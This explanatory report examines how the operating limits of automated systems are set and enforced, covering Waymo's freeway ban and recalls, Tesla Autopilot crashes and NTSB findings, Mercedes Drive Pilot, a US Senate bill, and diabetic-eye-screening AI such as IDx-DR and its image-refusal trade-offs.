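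California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits for driverless cars. On 11 November it barred Waymo from running cars without a human driver on any freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November. Waymo also took its cars off freeways in its other markets. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News.

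Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November and announced them the next day. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. One concerned the closed freeway lanes, and Waymo removed freeways from its service as an interim remedy. The permanent remedy was still in development, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

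The other was about police officers who direct traffic by hand, and it followed a crash on 8 May. The car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The car behaved wrongly within its operating limits. Narrower limits would hardly have helped, because an officer can start directing traffic at almost any junction and Waymo could exclude the situation only by leaving the city.

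### Why narrowing the limits is quicker than repairing the software

| Problem | Limits narrowed | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded higher-speed roads | The same day | Still in development 16 days later |
| Freeway construction zones, May | The next day | In every car after six weeks |
| Police hand signals | No change reported | In every car after six months |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn | In part after about five weeks, fully within two days of the last entries | Still in development on 20 November |

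To narrow the limits, Waymo has to choose a condition to exclude, change the maps or weather controls, and send the change to the fleet. It can do this before it knows why the cars went wrong, as it did on 19 May when it took them off freeways. The change also needs little new testing, because a car that avoids the freeway drives on streets where the fleet already operates.

A software fix takes longer because engineers have to find the cause, change the program and check that the change works without creating a fault elsewhere. Waymo then installs the new version in stages. Installing the hand-signal fix alone took from mid-September to 6 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

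A completed remedy can still fail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall of Waymos that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software, but The Straits Times reports that most of the violations regulators are now investigating happened after the company had declared the problem fixed. As with the hand-signal fault, the cars stopped correctly but started again too soon.

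The autumn entries show that a company may be slow to restrict where its vehicles drive even when it could do so quickly. Waymo could have closed all freeways to its fleet on the day of the first entry, but it waited about five weeks and then tried a narrower restriction, probably because a full closure is expensive. Barring vehicles only from freeways with closed lanes preserves much more of the service than a full closure, which requires only a map, but it requires up-to-date knowledge of every lane closure, and Waymo did not have that.

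Waymo could easily apply the flood limits to all 3,791 vehicles on the day of the incident because it owns every one and knows which software each runs. It had no outside owners or dealers to notify. To restrict privately owned cars in the same way, a manufacturer would have to take away something its customers had paid for.

Responding quickly also matters more when cars share software. One human driver misreading a row of cones doesn't affect other drivers, but every Waymo with the same software may misread them in the same way. Cars that reach the same spot may keep repeating the mistake until Waymo changes the limits or the software. That would explain why the entries came in groups, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November.

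Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that without freeways, passengers' routes and journey times change, and the fare may compare less well with Uber or Lyft. A 20-mile trip takes 20 minutes at 60 mph and 48 minutes at 25 mph. Keeping robotaxis off freeways reduces the danger to road crews, but it may slightly increase the danger to everyone else because it moves some driving onto city streets, which have more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians.

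### Comparing a restricted fleet with human drivers

Staying within their limits doesn't guarantee that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, used federal crash data to compare the two in Phoenix. Its researchers found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. They cautioned that the true gap is hard to measure because reporting requirements differ between human drivers and automated vehicles. A robotaxi company has to report many minor crashes that two human drivers would settle between themselves, which would make Waymo look worse than it is.

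Waymo's own figures are more favourable still. The company says that over 170 million miles without a human driver, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer such crashes per mile, and had 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo has an interest in these results, but independent figures are also favourable. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the rate per million miles was falling.

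Any such comparison depends on which human driving it uses as the baseline. Waymo's cars avoid some roads and some weather, and human drivers mostly don't. The invented figures below show how much this could matter. Suppose a robotaxi works only on city streets in ordinary weather and has 2 crashes per million miles. On the same streets, human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 8 in severe storms. On freeways they have 1. They drive 2% of their city miles in storms, and the last row assumes that half of all their miles are on freeways.

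| Human driving used for comparison | Human crashes per million miles | Robotaxi's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| City streets, ordinary weather | 4.00 | 50% |
| City streets, all weather | 4.08 | 51% |
| City streets and freeways, ordinary weather | 2.50 | 20% |

People drive few of their miles in storms, so including those miles in the human crash rate makes the robotaxi look only slightly safer by comparison. Including freeway miles makes it look much worse, because people crash less often per mile on freeways. For Waymo, the choice of roads is therefore likely to matter more than the weather. Its riders could not use freeways before November 2025, so most of its 170 million miles must come from city streets, and a fair comparison would use human driving on those streets. The effect of road choice could differ for serious injuries, which depend more on speed.

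Waymo tells its critics that its technology outperforms what The Straits Times calls "statistically comparable human benchmarks". A benchmark based on human driving on the same streets would answer the objection about roads, but it would not show whether the cars are ready for conditions they have mostly avoided, such as coming upon a row of traffic cones at 65 mph.

Crash rates can also omit the events that led to the freeway ban. At the time of the June recall, federal data contained four incidents with Waymos on or near freeways in the Phoenix area, and none involved a construction zone. But Waymo's filing describes six entries into freeway construction zones there in April. No crash followed, so the crash figures don't include them, even though such entries can endanger road crews.

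The company also says its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, Fox Business reports. That is about 380,000 passages from 11 April to 18 May, a period in which the filing describes 13 wrongful entries, or roughly one in 29,000. But the 10,000 presumably includes every small roadworks site on a city street. Freeway sites are probably a small fraction of the total, so the error rate there must be considerably higher. Judging that rate would also require knowing how often human drivers mistakenly enter closed freeway lanes.

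Even 170 million miles is too few to show that robotaxis have a lower death rate than human drivers. By the rule for failure-free testing, driving that distance without a death would rule out only rates above about 1.8 per 100 million miles. The rate for human drivers in the United States is lower than that, at a little over one death per 100 million miles.

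## Driver assistance used outside its intended conditions

Waymo can close a road to all its cars because it owns the fleet. A company that sells cars to the public can still program their driver assistance not to run outside its operating limits, or it can print the limits in the owner's manual and trust drivers to follow them. Tesla relied largely on the manual for Autopilot, and drivers died using Autopilot on roads where Tesla had advised against it.

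Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they make a level 2 system on SAE International's scale. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

### What Tesla advised and what the software allowed

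The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States and can recommend changes, but unlike the regulator NHTSA, it cannot order them. The NTSB report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes the "hard constraints" that Autopilot imposed automatically from the "soft constraints" that Tesla communicated through the manual and the instrument screen.

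| Condition | Tesla's advice to drivers | What the 2016 software did |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Use Autosteer on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps | Let drivers use Autosteer wherever it detected lane markings |
| City streets | Do not use the cruise control | Capped the cruising speed at 45 mph if it could not detect the speed limit |
| Hands | Keep them on the wheel at all times | Gave a first warning after one to five minutes above 45 mph, and usually none at lower speeds |

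Tesla could have used data the car already had to make Autosteer unavailable on roads it was not intended for. The car's software used satellite positioning, commercial road data and a camera that read speed signs to work out what kind of road it was on. It capped the cruising speed at 5 mph above the limit on undivided roads and allowed up to 90 mph on roads it classed as "preferred".

### Williston, 2016

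On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, into the path of a Tesla Model S. The car passed under the trailer at 74 mph, killing its driver. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise crossing traffic, so the car did not brake or warn the driver. Tesla recommended using Autopilot on limited-access roads. The highway was divided but had junctions, so it did not qualify, yet the software classed it as a preferred road.

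The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the collision. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It had displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to the Tesla driver's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed by allowing the driver to remain inattentive for long periods and to use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. It recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, add safeguards to limit driver assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for, and find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. It also asked NHTSA to develop a method of checking that the safeguards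 were in place.

Board member Christopher Hart argued in a separate statement that very few owners read the manual. He also found its wording ambiguous. Tesla allowed Autosteer on "highways", and Highway 27A is arguably a highway, so even a careful reader could have thought the road was permitted.

### Mountain View, 2018

The next of the three crashes happened on a freeway, the type of road Tesla intended Autopilot for. On 23 March 2018, in Mountain View, California, a Model X steered left out of its lane into the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit ramp. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, less than six seconds after it began to leave the lane. The driver, who had most likely been playing a game on his phone, died.

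The NTSB described the location as challenging for the system, with exits on both sides and faded lane markings. Tesla's published conditions called for clear markings, so the car was arguably outside them. But a rule restricting Autopilot by road type would still have allowed it there. Blocking it because of the markings would have required the car to detect that they were inadequate, using the same vision software whose fault caused it to stop following the lane.

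At this site, monitoring the driver would have been more useful than restricting where Autopilot could operate. In the 15 minutes before the crash, the driver took his hands off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds, and Autopilot gave no warning. At the time, it allowed drivers to keep their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes under certain highway conditions. The NTSB also found that the driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired the barrier's crash cushion, which another car had wrecked 11 days earlier.

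### Delray Beach, 2019

On 1 March 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm's driveway across US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. A Tesla Model 3 struck the trailer at 69 mph and passed underneath, killing the car's driver. Like the road at Williston, the highway was divided but open to crossing traffic, and it had 34 side roads and driveways in a five-mile stretch. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* places the highway clearly outside Autopilot's operational design domain (ODD).

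Tesla had by then shortened its warning times, but the change made no difference. The driver switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, the car gave its first warning only after about 25 seconds, in which it would have travelled almost half a mile. European rules for lane-keeping assistance required a warning within 15 seconds, which would also have been too late. Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe met those rules. If Autosteer had been unavailable on this road, the driver would have been steering the car himself when the truck pulled out.

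This time, the NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot could run as a contributing cause. It also named NHTSA's failure to develop a method for checking carmakers' safeguards. The five other carmakers had told the NTSB what they were doing about its recommendation on operating conditions, but Tesla had not officially responded.

### The defect investigation and the recall

NHTSA had opened an investigation after the Williston crash. Its summary, *NHTSA's Automatic vehicle control systems (2017)*, records that it closed the investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect in the design of the crash-avoidance systems. The agency then told the NTSB that it had no plans to develop the checking method and would act if it identified a trend of safety defects. The NTSB called this approach misguided because it relied on waiting for problems to occur.

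According to AutoInformed, NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021 into eleven incidents involving Teslas with Autosteer engaged and stationary emergency vehicles. The agency examined 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three types. The last column of the table shows later crashes of cars that already had the recall software.

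| Type of crash | Reported by 30 August 2023 | After the recall software, by spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 9 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 6 |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer by accident | 111 | 5 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

In the 211 frontal collisions, an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Across the investigation, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

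These counts show that drivers misused Autopilot, but without mileage figures they can't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. They also contain little information about road type. Only the loss-of-grip crashes are tied directly to conditions outside Tesla's recommendations, and blocking Autopilot by road type would not have prevented the ones on wet freeways.

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles on 12 December 2023, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). The company acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse, and it supplied the remedy as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

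- stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls off the highway
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot comes on
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system repeatedly has to cut off
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models
- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, so that accidentally overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control

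Tesla responded to the use of Autopilot outside its limits by requiring more of drivers there, but the software still let them use it off the highway.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to assess whether the remedy worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites the 20 new crashes and the agency's preliminary tests. With the cabin camera covered, testers could not find a difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Owners of cars already on the road had to turn on the one-pull option themselves, and testers could change the setting while driving.

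It is unclear whether NHTSA has since reached a conclusion about the remedy. By 2026 the agency was also investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which still requires supervision. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) lists an inquiry opened in October 2025 into manoeuvres that break traffic law. In March 2026, NHTSA moved a Full Self-Driving investigation to the stage that typically precedes a recall and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

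The NTSB's request that carmakers restrict these systems also appears to remain open. The agency's undated *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives a closing date for its request that trade associations notify their members, but none for its requests to the carmakers or to NHTSA.

### Should the car refuse?

Tesla told the NTSB that operating limits do not apply to level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Tesla considers Autopilot safe to use on undivided roads too, as long as the driver stays attentive and ready to take control. Ordinary cruise control already works on any road and leaves the driver to judge when to use it. Drivers can also notice hazards that a map does not show, such as roadworks or a tractor about to pull out.

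Carmakers can also argue that blocking Autosteer outside its intended conditions might itself cause crashes. A tired driver on a rural road will still be tired if the system refuses to engage, and may drift across the centre line when Autosteer might have kept the car in its lane. The fair comparison is therefore between the same drivers on the same road with and without the system. Assistance that performs worse on a rural road than on a freeway might still be better than none.

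Some invented figures show what this argument depends on. Suppose that on a certain kind of road, drivers without Autopilot have 2 crashes per million miles. With Autopilot they have 1.5 while they pay attention and 10 while they don't. If x is the share of Autopilot miles they drive inattentively, the two options are equally safe when:

1.5 × (1 − x) + 10 × x = 2

This gives x ≈ 0.06, so blocking Autopilot on that road would reduce crashes if drivers were inattentive for more than about 6% of those miles, and increase them otherwise.

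The NTSB replies that inattention is common and predictable. People are poor at watching a machine that works well for long periods, and they grow complacent because they rarely have to intervene. All four drivers in the Tesla crashes that the NTSB had investigated by 2020 had stopped supervising Autopilot. The NTSB investigated those cases because they ended in crashes, so we can't use them to estimate the share of miles in the example, but they do show how the arrangement fails. The NTSB wrote that Tesla had created "a system designed to fail" by relying on drivers to be attentive at all times and to know where the system is suitable.

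A block would also remove less help than the carmakers imply. The NTSB distinguishes Autopilot from forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which are meant to work on all roads. A car could disable continuous steering on a rural road and still brake for an obstacle. It could also steer briefly back into its lane if it drifted over a line, which would help the tired driver, though perhaps less than continuous steering.

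Comparable crash and mileage figures for each type of road would largely settle the question. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report crashes and miles driven with these systems on. In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for its mileage with and without Autopilot. Until such figures are public, the case for a block is strongest on roads with crossing traffic. At the time of these crashes, Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic, so safety there depended entirely on the driver's attention.

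### Cars that take over completely in narrow conditions

In a level 3 car, the driver may look away from the road while the system is driving, so the manufacturer can't rely on the driver to notice that the conditions are wrong. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in 2022, had tight operating limits that the car checked itself.

| Condition | Drive Pilot's limits at its German launch |
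|---|---|
| Road | Approved stretches of motorway, excluding tunnels and roadworks |
| Speed | Up to 60 km/h, so in practice mostly traffic jams |
| Weather | No rain or wet road surface |
| Light | Daylight |
| Temperature | At least a few degrees above freezing |
| Driver | In the seat, belted, awake and visible to a camera |

The temperature limit is a proxy for ice, which a car can't easily detect before driving over it. Mercedes later raised the maximum speed to 95 km/h, but only for cars following another vehicle in the right-hand lane.

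Germany approved Drive Pilot under UN Regulation 157, an international rule for cars that keep their lane without supervision. The regulation confines such systems to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally limited speed to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The driver can switch the system on only if the car confirms that the conditions are met.

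When the car is about to reach a limit, it signals the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the warning must intensify within four seconds and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. After at least ten seconds without a response, the car begins the regulation's "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

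For a limit the car can predict, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. The example below assumes that the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Minimum distance before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
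| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

When conditions change suddenly, such as in a burst of rain, the car cannot ask the driver to take over in advance and has to ask when it detects the change. It may then drive for ten seconds or more outside its intended conditions. Its designers therefore need to make it safe enough to drive in light rain until the driver takes over, even though rain is outside its limits.

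A car that stops in a fast traffic lane may be hit from behind, just as a robotaxi may. Hart objected to systems that stop the car this way in his statement on Williston. Drive Pilot's original speed limit reduced the danger because the traffic behind it was usually slow as well.

Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class presented in January 2026, reportedly because demand was low and the system was expensive to produce. Drive Pilot's limits had excluded most journeys, so owners paid for a feature they could seldom use. The company turned to a level 2 system that works on many more roads but requires the driver to keep watching. Such a system is easier to sell, but it again depends on the driver's attention, a dependence that the NTSB criticised in Autopilot.

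### The Stay in Your Lane Act

Senator Edward Markey introduced the Stay in Your Lane Act (S. 3536) on 17 December 2025. The bill would require manufacturers to define the ODD of their driving automation systems, submit the definition to NHTSA and publish its exact wording on a public website. It would also require them to ensure that the systems do not operate outside the ODD, as the NTSB recommended in 2017.

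The duty's effect would depend on the definitions. The NTSB uses "driving automation system" for everything from level 1 to level 5. If the bill's definition is as broad, it would cover Autopilot and even adaptive cruise control as well as robotaxis. Manufacturers would also set the limits for their own systems. A company could try to declare its system suitable for any road with lane markings, leaving it little to enforce. But it would have to make that claim publicly and might have to defend it after a crash, which would be harder than pointing to a warning in the manual.

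The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. As of April 2026, congress.wiki, an unofficial legislation tracker, listed no progress on the bill after the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

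## Eye-screening AI limited to approved cameras and usable images

An AI system that reads medical photographs works only on the pictures people give it, so its developers can limit which camera takes the pictures, who operates the camera, which patients qualify and how good the pictures have to be. IDx-DR, a program that screens for eye damage caused by diabetes, has all four limits. In April 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore.

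Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best when doctors catch it early, so people with diabetes should have regular eye examinations. In the United States, fewer than half follow the recommended schedule, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The AI system IDx-DR lets a family doctor's staff screen patients at the doctor's office. It checks only whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy and so needs to see an eye specialist.

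### What the label allows

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for use with one camera, the Topcon NW400, in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* sets the minimum age at 22 and excludes several groups, including pregnant women and anyone with blurred vision or other visual symptoms.

| Condition | Limit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Topcon NW400 | The clinic follows the label |
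| Patient | Aged 22 or over, with diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, no visual symptoms, not pregnant | Staff ask the patient or check the records |
| Operator | Four hours of training, in the 2018 trial | The maker and the clinic arrange it |
| Photographs | The right parts of the retina, in focus and well exposed | The software refuses all others |

The software's quality check covers only the last row. A sharp photograph of a pregnant woman's retina would pass the check, although retinopathy can worsen quickly during pregnancy.

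The label specifies a camera because cameras differ in colour, sharpness and how much of the retina they capture, and a model tested on images from one camera may misread images from another. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022) used images from Thailand's national screening programme, where clinics had at least seven camera models with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. A developer who permits only one camera only has to test the system on that camera's images, but clinics with a different camera must buy the approved one to use the system.

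### From photograph to result

In the trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, an examination began with two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. An image-quality algorithm then checked within seconds whether the four pictures showed the right areas and had good enough focus, colour and exposure. If the pictures failed, the operator learned whether the problem was the area shown or the image quality, and tried again.

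After three failed attempts, the operator gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils, waited up to half an hour and could try three more times. If those attempts also failed, the software returned "insufficient quality" instead of a diagnosis.

Once the pictures passed, a second algorithm searched them for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combined its findings into one of two results. Patients with a positive result go to a specialist. Under the American Academy of Ophthalmology's guidelines, patients with no retinopathy or only a mild form should have another check in a year. In ordinary use the analysis runs on a remote server (Lee, 2018), so the clinic also needs an internet connection.

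The quality check is an AI model, and AI models are unreliable at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but this one has the much easier task of finding a few known defects in one kind of picture. The quality check does not look for other diseases. Eleven patients in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR gave six of them a negative result. A negative result concerns only retinopathy, but a patient could easily think it means they are healthy.

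### The 2018 trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten American primary-care practices between January and July 2017. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated IDx-DR. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the retina's thickness, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without seeing IDx-DR's results. IDx, which Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial. To guard against interference, an outside firm locked the software and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

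Of the 900 people, 892 completed the procedures. The experts could not fully grade the images of 40 of them, and IDx-DR rejected the photographs of another 33, which left 819 for the main analysis.

| Measure | Count | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: people with more than mild retinopathy whom IDx-DR identified | 173 of 198 | 87.2% |
| Specificity: people without it whom IDx-DR cleared | 556 of 621 | 90.7% |
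| Patients with a usable set of images | 819 of 852 | 96.1% |

The first two rates differ slightly from the raw counts, which give 87.4% and 89.5%, because the researchers estimated them with a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrected for the extra patients with high blood sugar whom the trial recruited to get enough cases.

The researchers had set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the estimates exceeded both. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the target. IDx-DR did better on serious disease, flagging 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was at risk.

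An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Novice photographers probably account for some of the drop. Abràmoff and colleagues also say the comparison was harder, because the Wisconsin readers had pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina as IDx-DR's.

The 33 refusals are missing from both accuracy figures. Ten of those patients had more than mild retinopathy. If we count those ten as missed, the system found 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. Of the 73 patients left out of the main analysis for either reason, 48% had a lens that was cloudy or could not be graded, compared with 10% of the rest. Reporting accuracy only for accepted images may therefore hide how poorly a screening programme serves people with cataracts.

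Nearly a quarter of patients needed eye drops before IDx-DR would accept their photographs. Without the drops, it would have rejected the photographs of about 27% of patients instead of 4%.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the results took up to ten weeks. A Google system that was more than 90% accurate in earlier tests could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

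*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports what happened when nurses in 11 clinics used the eye-screening AI. Over eight months, Beede, who worked for Google, and the rest of the team watched the screenings and interviewed the nurses.

Like IDx-DR, Google's system rejected images below a set quality, and these made up more than a fifth of those nurses took. Part of the reason was that many nurses worked in poor lighting. The cameras photograph the retina through the pupil, which narrows in a bright room. MIT Technology Review reports that the nurses were also screening dozens of patients an hour, which left little time to get each picture right.

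When the system refused a patient's picture, staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. For some, this meant losing a day's work or finding transport. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a refused picture, and some spent time retaking or editing it. Editing might make the check less useful, because a brightened picture could pass without showing any more of the retina.

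The internet connection also caused delays because the system had to upload each picture for analysis. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

The team then changed what happened after the system refused an image. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that eye specialists began reviewing the refused images alongside the patients' medical records and referred only the patients who needed it. This spared some patients a trip but used more of the specialists' time, which the system was supposed to save.

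Thailand's "more than a fifth" and the American trial's 4% aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of images and the second is a share of patients after as many as six attempts. More than a third of the American patients needed at least one retake. If each retake followed a rejection, IDx-DR rejected roughly half of all the sets of photographs it received. The American operators may not have taken better pictures. They had time to keep trying and could wait half an hour for eye drops to work, which a nurse seeing dozens of patients an hour can't do. The two systems also had different quality thresholds, so the figures can't show which clinics took better photographs.

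According to a healthcare companion to the guidance by Hawkins, developers of medical AI have mostly made the mistake of defining the task narrowly, as turning images into a likelihood of disease. In Thailand, the written limit applied to the image, but whether a clinic could meet it depended on the room, the queue and the time available.

Refusal rates vary elsewhere too. *Validation of an Automated Screening System for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2021) covered 3,520 patients at ten primary-care centres and found that 11.6% of the images could not be graded.

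### How refusals change the number of cases found

A factory robot is no longer dangerous once it stops in its fallback state, but a patient whose photographs the software refuses is no safer than before and still needs an examination. The example below shows the effect of such refusals among 1,000 patients, of whom 240 have more than mild retinopathy, about the same share as in the American trial. It assumes a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% on accepted images, and that the disease is equally common among refused and accepted patients.

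| | 4% refused | 20% refused |
|---|---|---|
| Patients refused | 40 | 200 |
| Cases the system finds | 200 | 167 |
| Cases it misses in accepted images | 30 | 25 |
| Cases among refused patients | 10 | 48 |
| Share of all cases the system finds | 84% | 70% |
| Patients who need a specialist, including false alarms | 306 | 422 |

The developer could truthfully advertise 87% sensitivity for both columns, but with 20% refused, the system finds 33 fewer cases and specialists have 116 more people to see.

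The number of cases found depends on how many refused patients go to a specialist. If they all go and the specialist misses nothing, the total rises from 210 cases at the lower refusal rate to 215 at the higher one, because the specialist is more accurate than the software. If only half go, it falls from 205 to 191.

A clinic can lower its refusal rate by taking better photographs, with a darker room or eye drops, and this costs nothing in accuracy. Developers can also lower it by making the software accept worse photographs. Suppose that from such photographs the software would detect a share s of the cases, and that a share a of refused patients would go to a specialist who misses nothing. Refusal then finds more cases only when:

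a > s

If the software can detect 60% of cases from blurred pictures, refusing those pictures finds more cases only when over 60% of the refused patients turn up for their appointments. That is far from certain, because fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the examination schedule, though a specific referral may persuade more of them. However, a patient whose disease the software misses goes home reassured, possibly for a year, while a refused patient knows they don't have a result yet. This is a reason to refuse somewhat more often than the formula suggests.

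Two versions of IDx-DR show the same trade-off on a small scale. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a summary of an FDA filing, reports a sensitivity of 87.69% for version 2.3 and 87.37% for version 2.0. But version 2.3 produced a result for only 95.18% of patients, compared with 96.35% for version 2.0. If disease was equally common among patients who got no result, version 2.3 found about 83.5% of all cases and version 2.0 about 84.2%. The differences are too small to matter to a clinic, but they show that a version can be more sensitive on accepted images and still find slightly fewer cases overall.

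### Newer systems and cameras

Competing products have similar limits. The FDA cleared EyeArt for three cameras, two from Canon and the Topcon NW400. AEYE-DS, cleared in 2022 for the Topcon, needs only one photograph per eye. Innolitics (2022) lists a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91% for AEYE-DS, though the confidence interval for sensitivity is 83% to 97%.

Taking fewer photographs should reduce refusals. If each photograph had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, a set of four would pass 81% of the time and a set of two 90%. But with fewer photographs, the software would have less of the retina to analyze.

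Digital Diagnostics made the same choice in LumineticsGo, a version for a handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes the camera as cheaper than the Topcon, with lower contrast and a smaller view of the retina. The earlier results applied only to the Topcon, so the company paid for a new trial at eight primary-care practices in 2023. Permitting another camera is therefore much slower and more expensive than adding a road to a robotaxi's map.

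A usability study for a 2021 update of IDx-DR with a new interface found that people without training could take good enough pictures (Innolitics, 2021). Clearer on-screen instructions had apparently replaced some of the four-hour course.

There is less evidence from routine use than the spread of these systems would suggest. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review from March 2026, cites the maker's claim that IDx-DR is in more than 1,000 clinics, but the accuracy figures it quotes come from the 2018 trial. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports on three trials of AEYE-DS with over 1,200 patients in total. Some of its authors work for the system's maker, and operators get more supervision in a trial than they would in a busy clinic.

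*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) tested Google's system in conditions closer to everyday use, in Thailand's national screening programme from December 2018 to March 2020. Among 7,651 eligible patients, its accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy was 94.7%. Retinal specialists also read every image as a safeguard. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it can't be used to work out how many extra referrals came from refusing images.

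### Use outside the label

The FDA's limits restrict the company more than the doctor. The FDA's order specifies that IDx-DR is a prescription device, and US law lets doctors use a legally marketed device on their patients in ways its label does not cover. The FDA regards this as the practice of medicine, which it does not regulate. A doctor may therefore screen a 19-year-old with IDx-DR, but the trial included nobody under 22, so the trial's accuracy figures may not apply to that patient.

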